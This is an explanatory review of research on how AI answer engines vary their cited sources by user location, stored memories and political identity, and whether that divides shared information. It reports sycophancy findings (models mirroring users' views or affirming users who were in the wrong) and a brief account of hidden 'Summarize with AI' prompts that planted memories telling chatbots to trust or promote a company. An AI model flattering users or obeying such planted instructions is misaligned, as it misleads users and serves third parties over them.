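Chance can give two people different evidence, but the difference doesn't depend on what they believe. For example, if ten pages on a disputed question are good enough to cite, five leaning each way, and an engine picks four at random for each person, the two people may see different mixes of the two sides.

In one town, the engine picks four of the ten pages at random for each resident, so any two residents share 1.6 pages on average, whatever their politics. In a second town, it picks four at random from the five pages on each resident's own side. Two residents who agree share 3.2 pages on average, and two who disagree share none. If the second town is evenly divided, the average over all pairs is again 1.6.

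An auditor who measured only average overlap could not tell the two towns apart. In the first town, one answer in 21 cites pages from a single side, and the sources are drawn anew for each question. In the second, every answer is one-sided and favors the side the reader already leans toward. To detect sorting, an auditor has to check whether like-minded people share more sources than people who disagree. The audits of identical requests can't do this, because those requests contained no information about users' beliefs.

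Even when an engine knows nothing about a user, the user's beliefs can affect the sources through the wording of the question. Trielli and Diakopoulos found that liberals and conservatives searched for candidates in different terms but got much the same sources from Google in 2018. Wording may matter more in answer engines. A question mark can change the sources in an AI Overview, so a slanted phrase probably can too, though Grossman and colleagues tested only neutral edits.

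People also choose their engine, and the differences between engines are consistent across questions. If conservatives and liberals settled on different engines, they would get systematically different sources even if the engines knew nothing about them. There is some evidence that the politics of the sources does not drive the choice. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 1,534 comparisons from a site where people see two engines' answers and pick the better one. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited news outlets was significantly associated with which answer won. But those users were judging single answers, and a company's reputation may matter more when people pick an engine for daily use.

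### When different pages matter

If several reliable pages support the same fact, it makes little difference which of them an answer cites. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, when they put 500 search queries to Google in English and Chinese and to Baidu in Chinese. The AI summaries had median similarities in meaning of 0.70 to 0.81, but the sets of websites behind them barely overlapped, with Jaccard indices of 0.03 or less. The researchers warn against linking the two results, because they compared answers question by question but websites only in aggregate. Two answers can also score as highly similar and still give different dates.

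Variation seems to be greatest where there is no single right answer. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that answers to objective questions were more stable than answers to subjective ones. Across all their questions, two identical requests produced a different first item 32% of the time. That is mostly harmless when someone wants a board game, but less so when an engine consistently leaves something out. Asked about three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first every time, while Perplexity never listed it in 100 answers.

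Contested questions are riskier because an engine can give a verdict based on a particular set of pages. A third of the AI Overviews that Grossman and colleagues collected for debate questions opened with a yes or a no, on subjects such as whether to reform immigration laws. Only 5.6% of Gemini's answers did. Two people asking the same debate question could therefore get different kinds of answer, one a verdict and the other a survey of the arguments.

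Differences in the sources users see also matter when some of those sources are wrong. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said he had won. Someone whose answer left out that post might have learned that the fight had not happened yet.

When an AI answer about an election omits a source, it can also omit information. *AI and Elections*, an audit by the American elections group States United, found that Google's AI mentioned a state election website in 55.6% of its answers to voters' questions and ChatGPT in 39.4%. ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates for 88.9% of the questions about governors' races. A voter who gets a partial list has little reason to suspect that anyone is missing, and a neighbour who uses the same engine may get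 a partial list too.

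## How much do location and remembered facts about a user change the sources?

Two audits published in October 2026 tested how location and memory affect sources, one for each, and both allowed for chance. Location changed the sources a lot, mainly for questions with local answers. A single stored sentence about the user changed which news outlets AI models cited, but that experiment used a research set-up, and there is much less evidence about memory in the products people use.

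### Changing the user's location

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, wrote 300 questions on ten commercial topics, such as health care, insurance and cars, without naming a location in any of them. A hundred asked for something nearby ("best plumber near me"), a hundred had answers that depend on where the person lives (such as the sales tax on a car), and a hundred did not depend on place (such as "best robot vacuum").

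An engine can learn where someone is in two ways. The app can state a location when it passes on the question, or the engine can work out the location from the internet connection. To test stated locations, Chen and Koudas sent the questions to ChatGPT through OpenAI's developer interface with one of 15 US cities, one of four cities elsewhere (London, Toronto, Sydney or Dublin), or no location. To test the connection, they sent the questions to ChatGPT and Gemini without a stated location, both directly from Canada and through VPNs that made the requests appear to come from New York, Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They sent every request twice and collected 31,200 answers.

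To remove the effect of chance, the researchers used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap in cited websites between two identical requests, then subtracted the overlap between two requests from different places. An effect of 0 means that location made no difference beyond chance. The effect cannot be larger than the overlap between identical requests, so even a complete change of sources would usually score well below 1.

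| Comparison | Near me | Answer depends on place | Answer does not depend on place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, two US cities stated | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT, cities in two countries stated | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT, connections in two countries | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini, connections in two countries | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

Stating a different US city changed ChatGPT's sources for questions with local answers, and stating a different country changed them more. Changing the location of the internet connection had no effect on ChatGPT's sources, but that probably applies only to the developer interface. The ChatGPT app can infer a city from the user's IP address, so it may automatically add the location that Chen and Koudas stated by hand.

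Gemini showed the opposite pattern. Stating coordinates had no effect in a pilot test, and only the country of the connection mattered. Results for requests from New York and Los Angeles differed no more than results for identical requests. This fits Grossman and colleagues' finding that changing the US city had a very small effect on AI Overviews.

Location affected ChatGPT's searches in two ways. The model added the user's location to every search for a "near me" question and to 48% of searches for other questions that depend on place. "Credit unions in my area" became a search for credit unions near Boise, Idaho. The search system also adjusted its results to the user's location on its own. Even when neither of two searches named a place, their sources differed by 0.17. When a user in Boise asked when to plant tomatoes, ChatGPT cited Oregon State University's gardening advice.

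Users would want most of these differences. Two identical near-me requests to ChatGPT shared 23% of the businesses they recommended, compared with 4% for requests from two different places, but someone in Boise doesn't need a credit union in Miami. Among the questions whose answers depend on place, location mattered most for public services (0.57 between two US cities), because ChatGPT cited each state's own government sites. It mattered least for telecoms and utilities (0.02), where the sources were national carriers, comparison sites and the federal regulator. Each topic figure comes from only ten questions.

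Location also affected whether ChatGPT cited any sources. When Chen and Koudas gave no location, it responded to 63% of "near me" questions by asking for a ZIP code or city, and it cited sources in 46% of its answers overall. When they gave a location, it cited sources in 64% to 73% of its answers.

Gemini's 0.23 for questions that don't depend on location is harder to justify. The confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 0.27, so chance does not explain it. People in London and Sydney who ask which robot vacuum is best get noticeably different websites from Gemini. Query rewriting explains little of this, since Gemini named a country in its searches for only 4% of these answers. The difference probably arises when Google retrieves the pages. Gemini's brand and product recommendations differed less, at 0.07.

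Some difference in sources makes sense for questions about vacuum cleaners, because shops and models vary between countries, but it would make less sense for questions about vaccine safety or the causes of a war. None of the ten topics covered science or politics, so it is unclear whether Gemini's sources change as much for those subjects.

Using location can also lead an engine to show different sources to people with different politics, even if it has no data on their views. Matter and colleagues found this when Google favoured local news sites in 2020. If answer engines also favour local sites for political questions, a typical Democrat and a typical Republican will see different sources because they tend to live in different places, though neighbours who disagree will see similar ones.

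Chen and Koudas used small models, gpt-5.4-mini and gemini-3.1-flash-lite, which may differ from what people get in the apps. They repeated part of the ChatGPT test with the full-size GPT-5.4 on 60 questions, and the location effects were at least as large. They didn't do this for Gemini. Their VPN connections also came from data centers, and Gemini may localize more finely for a home connection.

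### One sentence of memory

In April 2026, no study had directly tested how personalization features affect the news sources people get, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026). The first detailed test came six months later, in Hagar's *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026).

Hagar took five questions about the 2026 US midterms from the LLM Election Observatory, a project that collects AI answers about the election. The questions covered what the election's consequences would be, whether fraud was likely to play a role, how voters could stay informed, which party would win the Senate, and whether recent stories might affect Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan. For each question, Hagar prepared ten search results. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from the centre and three from the right, based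 on AllSides' ratings of news outlets' political leaning. The tenth made a false or conspiratorial claim, such as that fabricated mail ballots had changed Senate results in Nevada.

Six models answered the questions, three from OpenAI (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra) and three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5). Whatever a model searched for, it got the same ten results and could open any of them. Just before the question, it received either one short memory about the user, with no instructions on how to use it, or no memory. Each of the nine memories was about the user's political party, occupation, favourite publisher, distrust of the media or, as a placebo, the houseplant on their desk.

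Each model answered each question ten times under each condition, for a total of 3,000 trials. Hagar shuffled the order of the search results between repetitions and compared every answer with a no-memory answer that had the results in the same order. For party, occupation and media distrust, the main measure was partisan balance. This is the number of right-leaning sources among the first three citations, minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by the number of citations counted. It runs from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right).

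| Memory | Outcome | Change from no memory | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | That publisher is in the first three citations | +33.0 points | 28.7 to 37.7 |
| Likes a centrist publisher | Same | +32.7 points | 28.0 to 37.3 |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | Same | +39.0 points | 34.3 to 43.7 |
| Republican | Partisan balance | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
| Democrat | Partisan balance | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
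| College professor | Partisan balance | −0.04 | −0.074 to −0.001 |
| Real estate broker | Partisan balance | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.01 |
| Houseplant | Partisan balance | +0.013 | −0.025 to 0.051 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Partisan balance | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Cites the misinformation article anywhere | +6.3 points | 2.7 to 10.0 |

Naming a favourite publisher in the user's memory had by far the clearest effect, but the effect differed by model. Without a memory, the GPT models cited about three of the ten sources, so naming a favourite often added a publisher they would otherwise have left out. GPT-6 Luna cited a right-leaning favourite in 58% of answers, up from 8% without the memory. The Claude models already cited about seven of the ten, so naming a favourite mostly moved it up the list.

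Party had a much smaller effect. The shift of 0.125 is like swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about one answer in five, and it was statistically significant for only two of the six models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The gap between a known Republican and a known Democrat was 0.16, or about one swap in every four answers, which is far from the imaginary town where every answer drew only on the reader's own side.

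The starting point also matters. With no memory, all six models leaned left in their first three citations, by between 0.10 and 0.36. The Republican memory therefore moved the citations towards an even balance on average. Hagar suggests that the existing lean left less room for the Democrat memory to push further left, which could be why its effect was not statistically significant. (Compared with the houseplant instead of no memory, the Democrat shift was slightly larger, at −0.052, with an interval that excluded zero.)

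Occupation had no clear effect. Professor is among the most Democratic occupations in the United States and real estate broker among the most Republican, so if the model guessed politics from jobs, the sources for the two should have shifted in opposite directions, but both shifted slightly left. The interval for professors just excludes zero, but Hagar's significance test gave a p-value of 0.07 even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

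A memory that the user distrusts the media led to more citations of the misinformation article, mostly because of Claude Opus 5.5, which cited it in 54% of its answers, up from 24% without a memory. Fable 5.1 went from 6% to 20% and Sonnet 5.5 fell from 26% to 20%, but neither change was significant. The three OpenAI models never cited it. The article rarely appeared early in an answer, and the memory did not change how often it was cited first.

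There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The memory described someone who distrusted the media and was also developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the midterms, so Hagar can't tell which part had the effect. Hagar also counted every citation of the article, even when the answer cited it to criticize the claim. An answer that raises the false claim and rebuts it may be more useful to someone building a theory about election fraud than one that never mentions it.

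The averages across models are more reliable than the figures for any single model. The houseplant memory had no effect on average, but it shifted Opus 5.5 right by 0.133. The memory about media distrust shifted that model by 0.173, which is not much larger, so much of its apparent effect there could be noise.

### From the experiment to real products

Hagar warns that the results may not carry over to commercial tools. The effect on sources there could be larger or smaller. It could be larger because the experiment fixed the search results, so the models could not use a memory to rewrite queries, as ChatGPT does. A model that added "conservative" to a search could change the whole pool of pages. The effect could be smaller because the experiment put a single sentence right before the question, where it was hard to miss. Real accounts hold many memories, most of them unrelated to the question,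 and ChatGPT does not search them every time. The experiment also used only five questions about one election, so it provides little evidence about health, science or shopping.

Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, used live web search, so their models could rewrite queries. In May 2026 they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about the positions of 13 political parties in the United States and Japan, and collected 3,861 answers. Each model received a user profile describing a well-informed conservative, a well-informed progressive, or a neutral person who knew nothing about politics. They sorted the cited publishers by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there, from social media (easiest) to government and academic sites (hardest).

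The mix of publishers was nearly identical for all three profiles, in both countries and on all three models. This need not contradict Hagar's finding, because the two studies measured different things. Mochizuki and Noguchi counted news outlets as one category, so a progressive who got The New York Times and a conservative who got Fox News would have counted as getting the same kind of source. Their questions also named a party, and the party's own website is an obvious source for its positions. GPT-5 took 67% of its American citations from such sites.

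Their result agrees with Hagar's on one point. They found that a user's stated politics did not lead the models to weaker kinds of publisher. In Hagar's experiment, the memory about distrust raised citations of the misinformation article, but the Republican and Democrat memories had no detectable effect.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) came closer to ordinary use by testing the ChatGPT app, which then ran on GPT-4o. The researchers opened three new accounts and chatted from two of them as users with opposing views on abortion, gun rights, vaccination, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. They kept memory off in the third account, where they also entered the same views as standing instructions. They then asked eight questions in new chats.

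ChatGPT was asked twice, on different days, for three news articles from March 2025. The stories it chose changed a lot between the two days but showed no connection to the account's politics. The broken ceasefire in Gaza, for example, came up for the Republican, Democratic and neutral accounts. Answers to open questions did vary with the account's politics. Asked how to improve America, ChatGPT recommended finishing the border barriers when it had the Republican instructions and automatic voter registration when it had the Democratic ones.

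This is weak evidence either way. Most questions got a single answer per condition, so chance could explain many of the differences. The researchers also measured how many words the answers shared. On average, the Republican account's answers overlapped about as much with the Democratic account's (0.24) as with the answers ChatGPT gave when the same Republican views were entered as instructions (0.23), so the conclusion that answers followed politics rests on the researchers' own reading of the text. They also did not record which outlets ChatGPT drew on for its news stories.

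Audits of live products are the most realistic, but they rarely show how much memory changes the sources, because auditors usually exclude it on purpose. For *Sources of Truth*, annotators logged out and used private windows so that their own histories would not affect the citations, which makes sense for comparing engines.

Researchers can control memory through developer interfaces instead, but this is less realistic. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), a comparison covering ChatGPT 5.2 to 5.5, concludes that OpenAI's developer interface only partly reproduces the sources on ChatGPT's website. It matches the source websites better than the exact pages. Chen and Koudas compared websites, so this is less of a problem for their audit than for one that compared pages.

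### Stated and inferred identity

Researchers know more about how a user's identity changes the text of an answer than about how it changes the sources. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost daily from July to November 2024. Some versions of the questions began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". These statements changed every model's answers to some degree. Answers from the Gemini models changed most, followed by Claude and then GPT, and the effect was strongest for questions about candidates, election events and the election's significance. All of these models date from before July 2024.

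Newer work suggests that the problem persists. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, and found that answers moved towards the user's position when the user stated a political ideology. Replacing one side's terms with the other's in an otherwise identical question reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of cases for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for closed models.

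An engine can respond to a user's opinion or to a label describing the user. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates the two by giving models one, the other, both or neither. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or mirror their views.) A model can simply agree with a stated opinion, but if a person gives only a label, it has to infer their views from a stereotype. When models received both, the combined effect was not simply the sum of the two.

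Both kinds of cue require the person to say something about themselves. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model has only a user's ordinary conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask, sending 90 queries each on average. The researchers then generated new answers with that history, with a memory profile summarizing it, or with neither.

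For personal advice, memory profiles made models less likely to tell people they were in the wrong. This kind of agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly for GPT-5.1. The students also rated how well political explanations reflected their own views. Their history raised these ratings by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model had inferred their politics correctly. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71% of the students somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%.

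This helps explain Hagar's result for occupations, since a job title reveals much less about a user than two weeks of conversation. An engine could plausibly infer a regular user's politics from chat history, even if "The user works as a real estate broker" has no effect. We don't yet know whether the engine would then choose different sources, because Jain and colleagues studied only the wording of answers.

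Several of these studies also suggest that the default answers are closer to what a liberal would get. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found that answers generated without stored views were most like the answers for a Democrat, and Hagar's models cited left-leaning sources more often when they had no information about the user. Mochizuki and Noguchi cite earlier research in which models without web search shifted a lot for conservative users and only slightly for progressive ones. If that holds for sources, personalization will change what conservatives see more than what liberals see, because liberals already get something close to the default.

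Some users tell the engine which sources they want. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat named Taylor who used Claude to decide how to vote in the primary for mayor of Los Angeles. Taylor asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups, and Claude supplied voter guides and recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass. Claude did what she asked, so this is an effect of how she worded her request. But an engine with memory could store her preference and apply it months later to a question where she hadn't asked for progressive sources.

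### What engines store and what users know

How often real accounts contain memories like Hagar's depends on what engines store. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, who had requested their data from OpenAI under EU data protection law and donated it. The histories contained 2,050 stored memories, from 65 of the 80 people.

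ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without a direct request. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "save" in the user's message, so they may have missed a few requests phrased differently. About 28% of the memories contained personal data as the law defines it, and 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive details unless the user asks.

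Most memories were accurate. The researchers had a language model check each memory against everything the user had written. It rated 77% as directly stated or a fair paraphrase, 14% as logical inferences, and the rest as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". Stored preferences like this are close to the kind of memory that had the strongest effect in Hagar's experiment. Someone who once asked for a summary of a Fox News article could have a preference for Fox News stored without ever expressing one.

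Preferences and goals are also what ChatGPT stores most. Just over half of the memories described the person's state of mind, and 73% of those recorded wishes, preferences or aims. Only 11% recorded beliefs, which here include values, self-image and opinions. Explicit political labels such as "Republican" are probably rare in real accounts, so memory may be more likely to affect someone's news through a favourite publisher.

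ChatGPT may also store some political views more readily than others. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu needed eight messages before it saved support for abortion rights, but it then saved support for DEI programs and gun control at the first mention. In the Republican account, it saved nothing after 20 messages opposing DEI programs and 10 expressing concern about vaccines, and it argued against both positions. It stored them only when the researchers told it to. The study used one account on each side in 2025, so the difference may not be typical. Vaccine claims in particular may trigger safety rules unrelated to party.

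People have trouble telling when a memory has influenced an answer. Berkman Klein Center's *Your Chatbot has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* (2026) quotes its chief AI scientist, Josh Joseph, on a person who mentions being stressed about money and asks for career advice weeks later. The chatbot steers them towards better-paid jobs over ones that might suit them better, and they never find out why. Stored facts can also be out of date. For Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a reporter asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on what it remembered. The picture included a wedding ring, though the reporter was no longer married.

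The same problem is harder to notice with sources. A wedding ring is obviously wrong, but a list of four respectable news sites looks normal whether or not a memory influenced it. Many users also assume the answers are neutral. In separate research described by Columbia Journalism Review, Hagar interviewed 20 people, and all of them preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly because they thought AI was less biased.

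Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, found in July 2025 that chatbots sometimes deleted memories when asked but at other times could bring deleted ones back.

Other people can add memories as well. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies had hidden instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. When someone clicked, the instructions told their chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. The researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Hagar's experiment suggests why a publisher might try this, since one sentence saying that the user liked a publisher put it among the first three citations in roughly a third more answers. A user might find such an instruction in their chatbot's list of saved memories, but only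 if they thought to look.

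## Do AI answers leave people with less information in common?

Audits show which sources an engine gives to different people, but not whether those people end up knowing or believing different things. Researchers have begun to test that directly, mostly by comparing people who got AI answers with people who used ordinary search. So far, the people who got AI answers have not been worse informed or had less in common. Only one small experiment gave some people documents chosen to match their views and others a balanced set, and it also changed the chatbot's instructions, so it can't isolate the effect of the documents. The research is therefore better evidence about AI answers in general than about personalization.

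### The Washington Post experiment

The largest experiment ran on The Washington Post's website from October 1 to November 7, 2024. The Post randomly assigned 37,561 readers who searched the site to one of two versions. Of these, 26,639 got the usual ranked list of Post articles, and 10,922 got an AI answer above the list, citing up to five articles. Both versions searched the same archive. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed the records in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*.

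The researchers used software to sort the articles into 58 topics. As the information readers had in common, they used the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the group without AI answers. Each article a reader opened and each AI answer that appeared on the reader's screen counted as one item. An item that was 60% about shared topics added 0.6 to the reader's total for those topics.

| | Search results only | With AI answers |
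|---|---|---|
| Shared topics, items per reader | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Other topics, items per reader | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| Readers reached by a shared topic | 36.9% | 55.4% |
| The same, counting only opened articles | 36.9% | 35.1% |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Reading spent on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% |

The effective number of topics takes account of how evenly a person divides their reading among topics. The formula is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the share of reading that goes to each topic. Someone who reads equally about four topics scores 4. Someone who spends 97% of their reading on one topic and 1% on each of three others scores about 1.2.

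Readers with AI answers had more information in common, but they also spread their attention more widely. They took in 69% more about the shared topics, which reached 55% of readers, up from 37%. They also took in 95% more about everything else, so the shared topics fell from 50% to 46% of all the information they took in.

The readers ran 29% more searches and got 41% more information from each one, while spending only 13% more time on the site. After a search, they were 21 percentage points less likely to open an article from the ordinary list, 14 points more likely to open a cited article, and 11 points more likely to search again without opening anything.

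Most of the gain depends on counting an AI answer as read once it appears. Lee and colleagues counted a reader who searched, skimmed the headlines and left as having taken in one item if an AI answer appeared, but nothing if the reader saw the ordinary list. When they counted only opened articles, there was a small but statistically significant drop in the number of readers the shared topics reached in the AI group.

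That doesn't cancel the finding, because some people surely read the answers. The rise in total information also held when the researchers measured words and time on the page. But people don't necessarily read the words on their screens, just as they didn't necessarily open the links Google showed them. The true change in reach probably lies between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 18.

The experiment also measured overlap in topics rather than sources, so two readers who both asked about the election had a topic in common even if their answers cited entirely different articles and stressed different facts. Those articles all came from one newspaper. An engine that searches the whole web could answer the same question from a news agency for one person and from a conspiracy site for another, and a count of topics would miss the difference. The Post also didn't tailor its answers to individual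 readers. The results are good evidence that adding AI answers to a news search doesn't have to split up an audience, but they don't show what tailored answers would do.

### What people believe after asking a chatbot

Researchers can also look for harm by testing what people believe after using AI answers. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) begins with a survey of 2,499 people in Britain just after the general election of July 2024. It estimates that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up political information relevant to their vote.

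They then asked 1,147 people to research political issues with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or an internet search engine. Participants rated their belief in true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person researched two of the four topics, and the other two served as a comparison. Research strengthened belief in true statements and weakened belief in false ones, and the effect was almost the same with either tool. In their statistical model, the effect of researching a topic was 0.26, and the difference between the tools was 0.02 (interval −0.09 to 0.13).

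In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey got a similar result in the United States. People who used ChatGPT to learn about crime rates or vaccine safety learned more than people with no outside help, but no more than people who used Google.

In a further trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to support whatever the user already believed. It changed beliefs no differently from the ordinary version. That is reassuring about flattery, but the chatbots did not search the web, so the trial did not test what happens when the evidence is one-sided.

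The closest test of one-sided evidence is *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), which asked Americans to research a policy question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and write a short essay. Each question had its own collection of 47 documents, 18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral. In the first experiment, 115 people searched the full collection, some with an ordinary search engine and the rest with a chatbot based on GPT-4.

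Chatbot users asked more questions that favoured their own side than search-engine users did. The share of queries that agreed with the user's prior view exceeded the share that disagreed by 15 to 16 percentage points for the chatbot and 1.5 points for the search engine. At about three and a half queries each, that is about one extra question favouring their own side for every two chatbot users. Their opinions did not change, and their essays were no more one-sided. But when they later read one article on each side, they showed a stronger preference than search-engine users for the article they agreed with.

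In the second experiment, one chatbot drew only on neutral documents and those that agreed with the user, and another drew only on neutral documents and those that disagreed. The researchers also told each chatbot to lean the same way as its documents. They compared the users of both chatbots with the chatbot users from the first experiment.

| | Agreeing chatbot | Balanced chatbot | Disagreeing chatbot |
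|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt of queries towards own view | 43% | 16% | 12% |
| Tilt of essay towards own view | 52% | 35% | 16% |
| Change of opinion towards own view (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

People with the agreeing chatbot asked far more one-sided questions. Their opinions also hardened slightly, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). They did not rate it as noticeably more biased than the balanced chatbot, but people did notice when a chatbot opposed their views. People could therefore fail to notice that their sources have been tailored, because those sources agree with them.

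The results need caution because each chatbot had only about 75 users, and people were not randomly assigned to a version. The balanced group had taken part in an earlier experiment. The researchers also changed the documents and the instructions together, so it is unclear which change had the effect. The larger British trials deserve more weight on whether chatbots distort beliefs, but only Sharma and colleagues changed the documents.

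### A bot with tailored sources that corrected people

Tailored sources can also lead people towards the truth. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,265 people between October and December 2024, around the US presidential election. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they believed an objectively true or false political statement about immigration, inflation, overpopulation, or fuel and oil. They then read other responses to the same statement and could change their rating.

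The control group read three responses from other participants. The treatment group read two, plus one from a bot based on GPT-4o-mini. A separate model first predicted which news outlets each person preferred and which style of argument would suit them. The bot then searched more than 70,000 articles from ten outlets, balanced between left, right and centre, and summarized the relevant ones in that style. The researchers also told the bot whether the statement was true.

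People who read the bot's response moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on average, compared with 0.10 for the control group, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Participants could choose whose responses to keep seeing in later rounds, and 70% of those with a bot followed it at least once. The people they followed also tended to have more accurate beliefs than the people the control group followed.

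The experiment did not include an untailored bot, so it can't show how much the tailoring contributed. Unlike the control group, the treatment group got an explanation that was accurate and sourced as well as tailored to them. A bot that gave everyone the same explanation might have had just as large an effect. The tailoring may have helped, since Proma and colleagues cite earlier studies in which personalized messages often persuaded people better than general ones.

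Unlike answer engines, the bot also started with the right answer and then looked for sources, so its choice of outlet could affect how it argued but not what it concluded. An engine that bases its answer on a user's favourite outlets could reach the wrong conclusion. The researchers warn that a similar bot without their safeguards could spread misinformation.

### Does AI make everyone's information the same?

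Some researchers worry about the opposite, that AI narrows the range of ideas people come across until everyone gets the same account. They call the extreme case "knowledge collapse". *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 language models on 155 topics. These included general subjects such as democracy, as well as historical events and public figures from 12 countries.

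For each topic, the researchers gave every model 200 differently worded requests, such as a request for an essay. They split 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then measured diversity with the formula that Lee and colleagues used for topics. A score of 1,000 means the claims were as diverse as 1,000 equally common claims. For comparison, they did the same with up to 40 pages from a Google search on each topic.

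Every model scored below the web pages. The best, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the search results. The researchers consider that gap a minimum because of how they matched the samples. But newer models were generally more diverse than older ones, with Alibaba's Qwen models the main exception, so the trend up to 2025 was evidence against collapse.

Giving models text from search results raised their diversity by about 657 from a baseline of 940. That matters for answer engines, which always search. Diversity rose more for some countries' topics than for others, probably because the researchers ran the searches from the United States. For five of the eight countries they compared, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia more closely than Wikipedia in the local language. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones.

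The comparison with Google favors search, since few people read 40 pages on a topic. It also measures the range of claims available to a whole population that asks in many different ways. A person who asks once gets a small part of that range from either source, and the score doesn't show whether two people get the same part.

In the audit by Li and colleagues, AI summaries from different engines were close in meaning even though their source websites barely overlapped. People could therefore end up with the same account of a subject but no shared evidence for checking it. They could also see the same few sources and get quite different summaries.

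### Do chatbots pull opinion towards the centre?

In 2026, several commentators argued that AI could reverse some of the division they blame on social media. The Ukrainian site Hvylya reports that the American writer Dylan Matthews called language models an "epistemically converging" technology, meaning that they bring people's pictures of reality closer together. In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper (2026) quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who calls language models "a technocratising force" that moves influence back towards experts. According to Hvylya, Williams also compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to assemble facts for the public.

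The argument depends on chatbots behaving differently from social media. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, attributes the difference to the companies' customers, since social media companies profit from engagement, while AI companies sell to lawyers, bankers and consultants who need accurate answers. The historian Stephen Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, argues that models produce the most likely answer given their training data, and that this answer tends towards the conventional view. He compares them to the American television networks of the 1950s and 1960s, which gave most people much the same news but pushed dissenting voices to the margins. He expects AI to produce groupthink as well as consensus.

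John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times tried to quantify the idea in March. According to a critique by James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), he had language models play the part of users, gave half of them opinions based on survey data, and had them discuss politics with the main chatbots. He then calculated each simulated user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's response. Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% is arbitrary. The study cited to support it measured chatbots that were instructed to persuade people, which ordinary chatbots are not.

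The calculation also shows that two users' opinions move closer together only if the chatbot's answers to them are closer together than their opinions already were. Suppose the users have opinions of 2 and 8 on a ten-point scale. If the chatbot's answer to both is 5, they move to 2.6 and 7.4, and the gap between them shrinks from 6 to 4.8. If its answers are 2 and 8, they stay where they were. If its answers are 0 and 10, they move to 1.6 and 8.4, and the gap grows to 6.8. Changing the 20% changes only how far they move.

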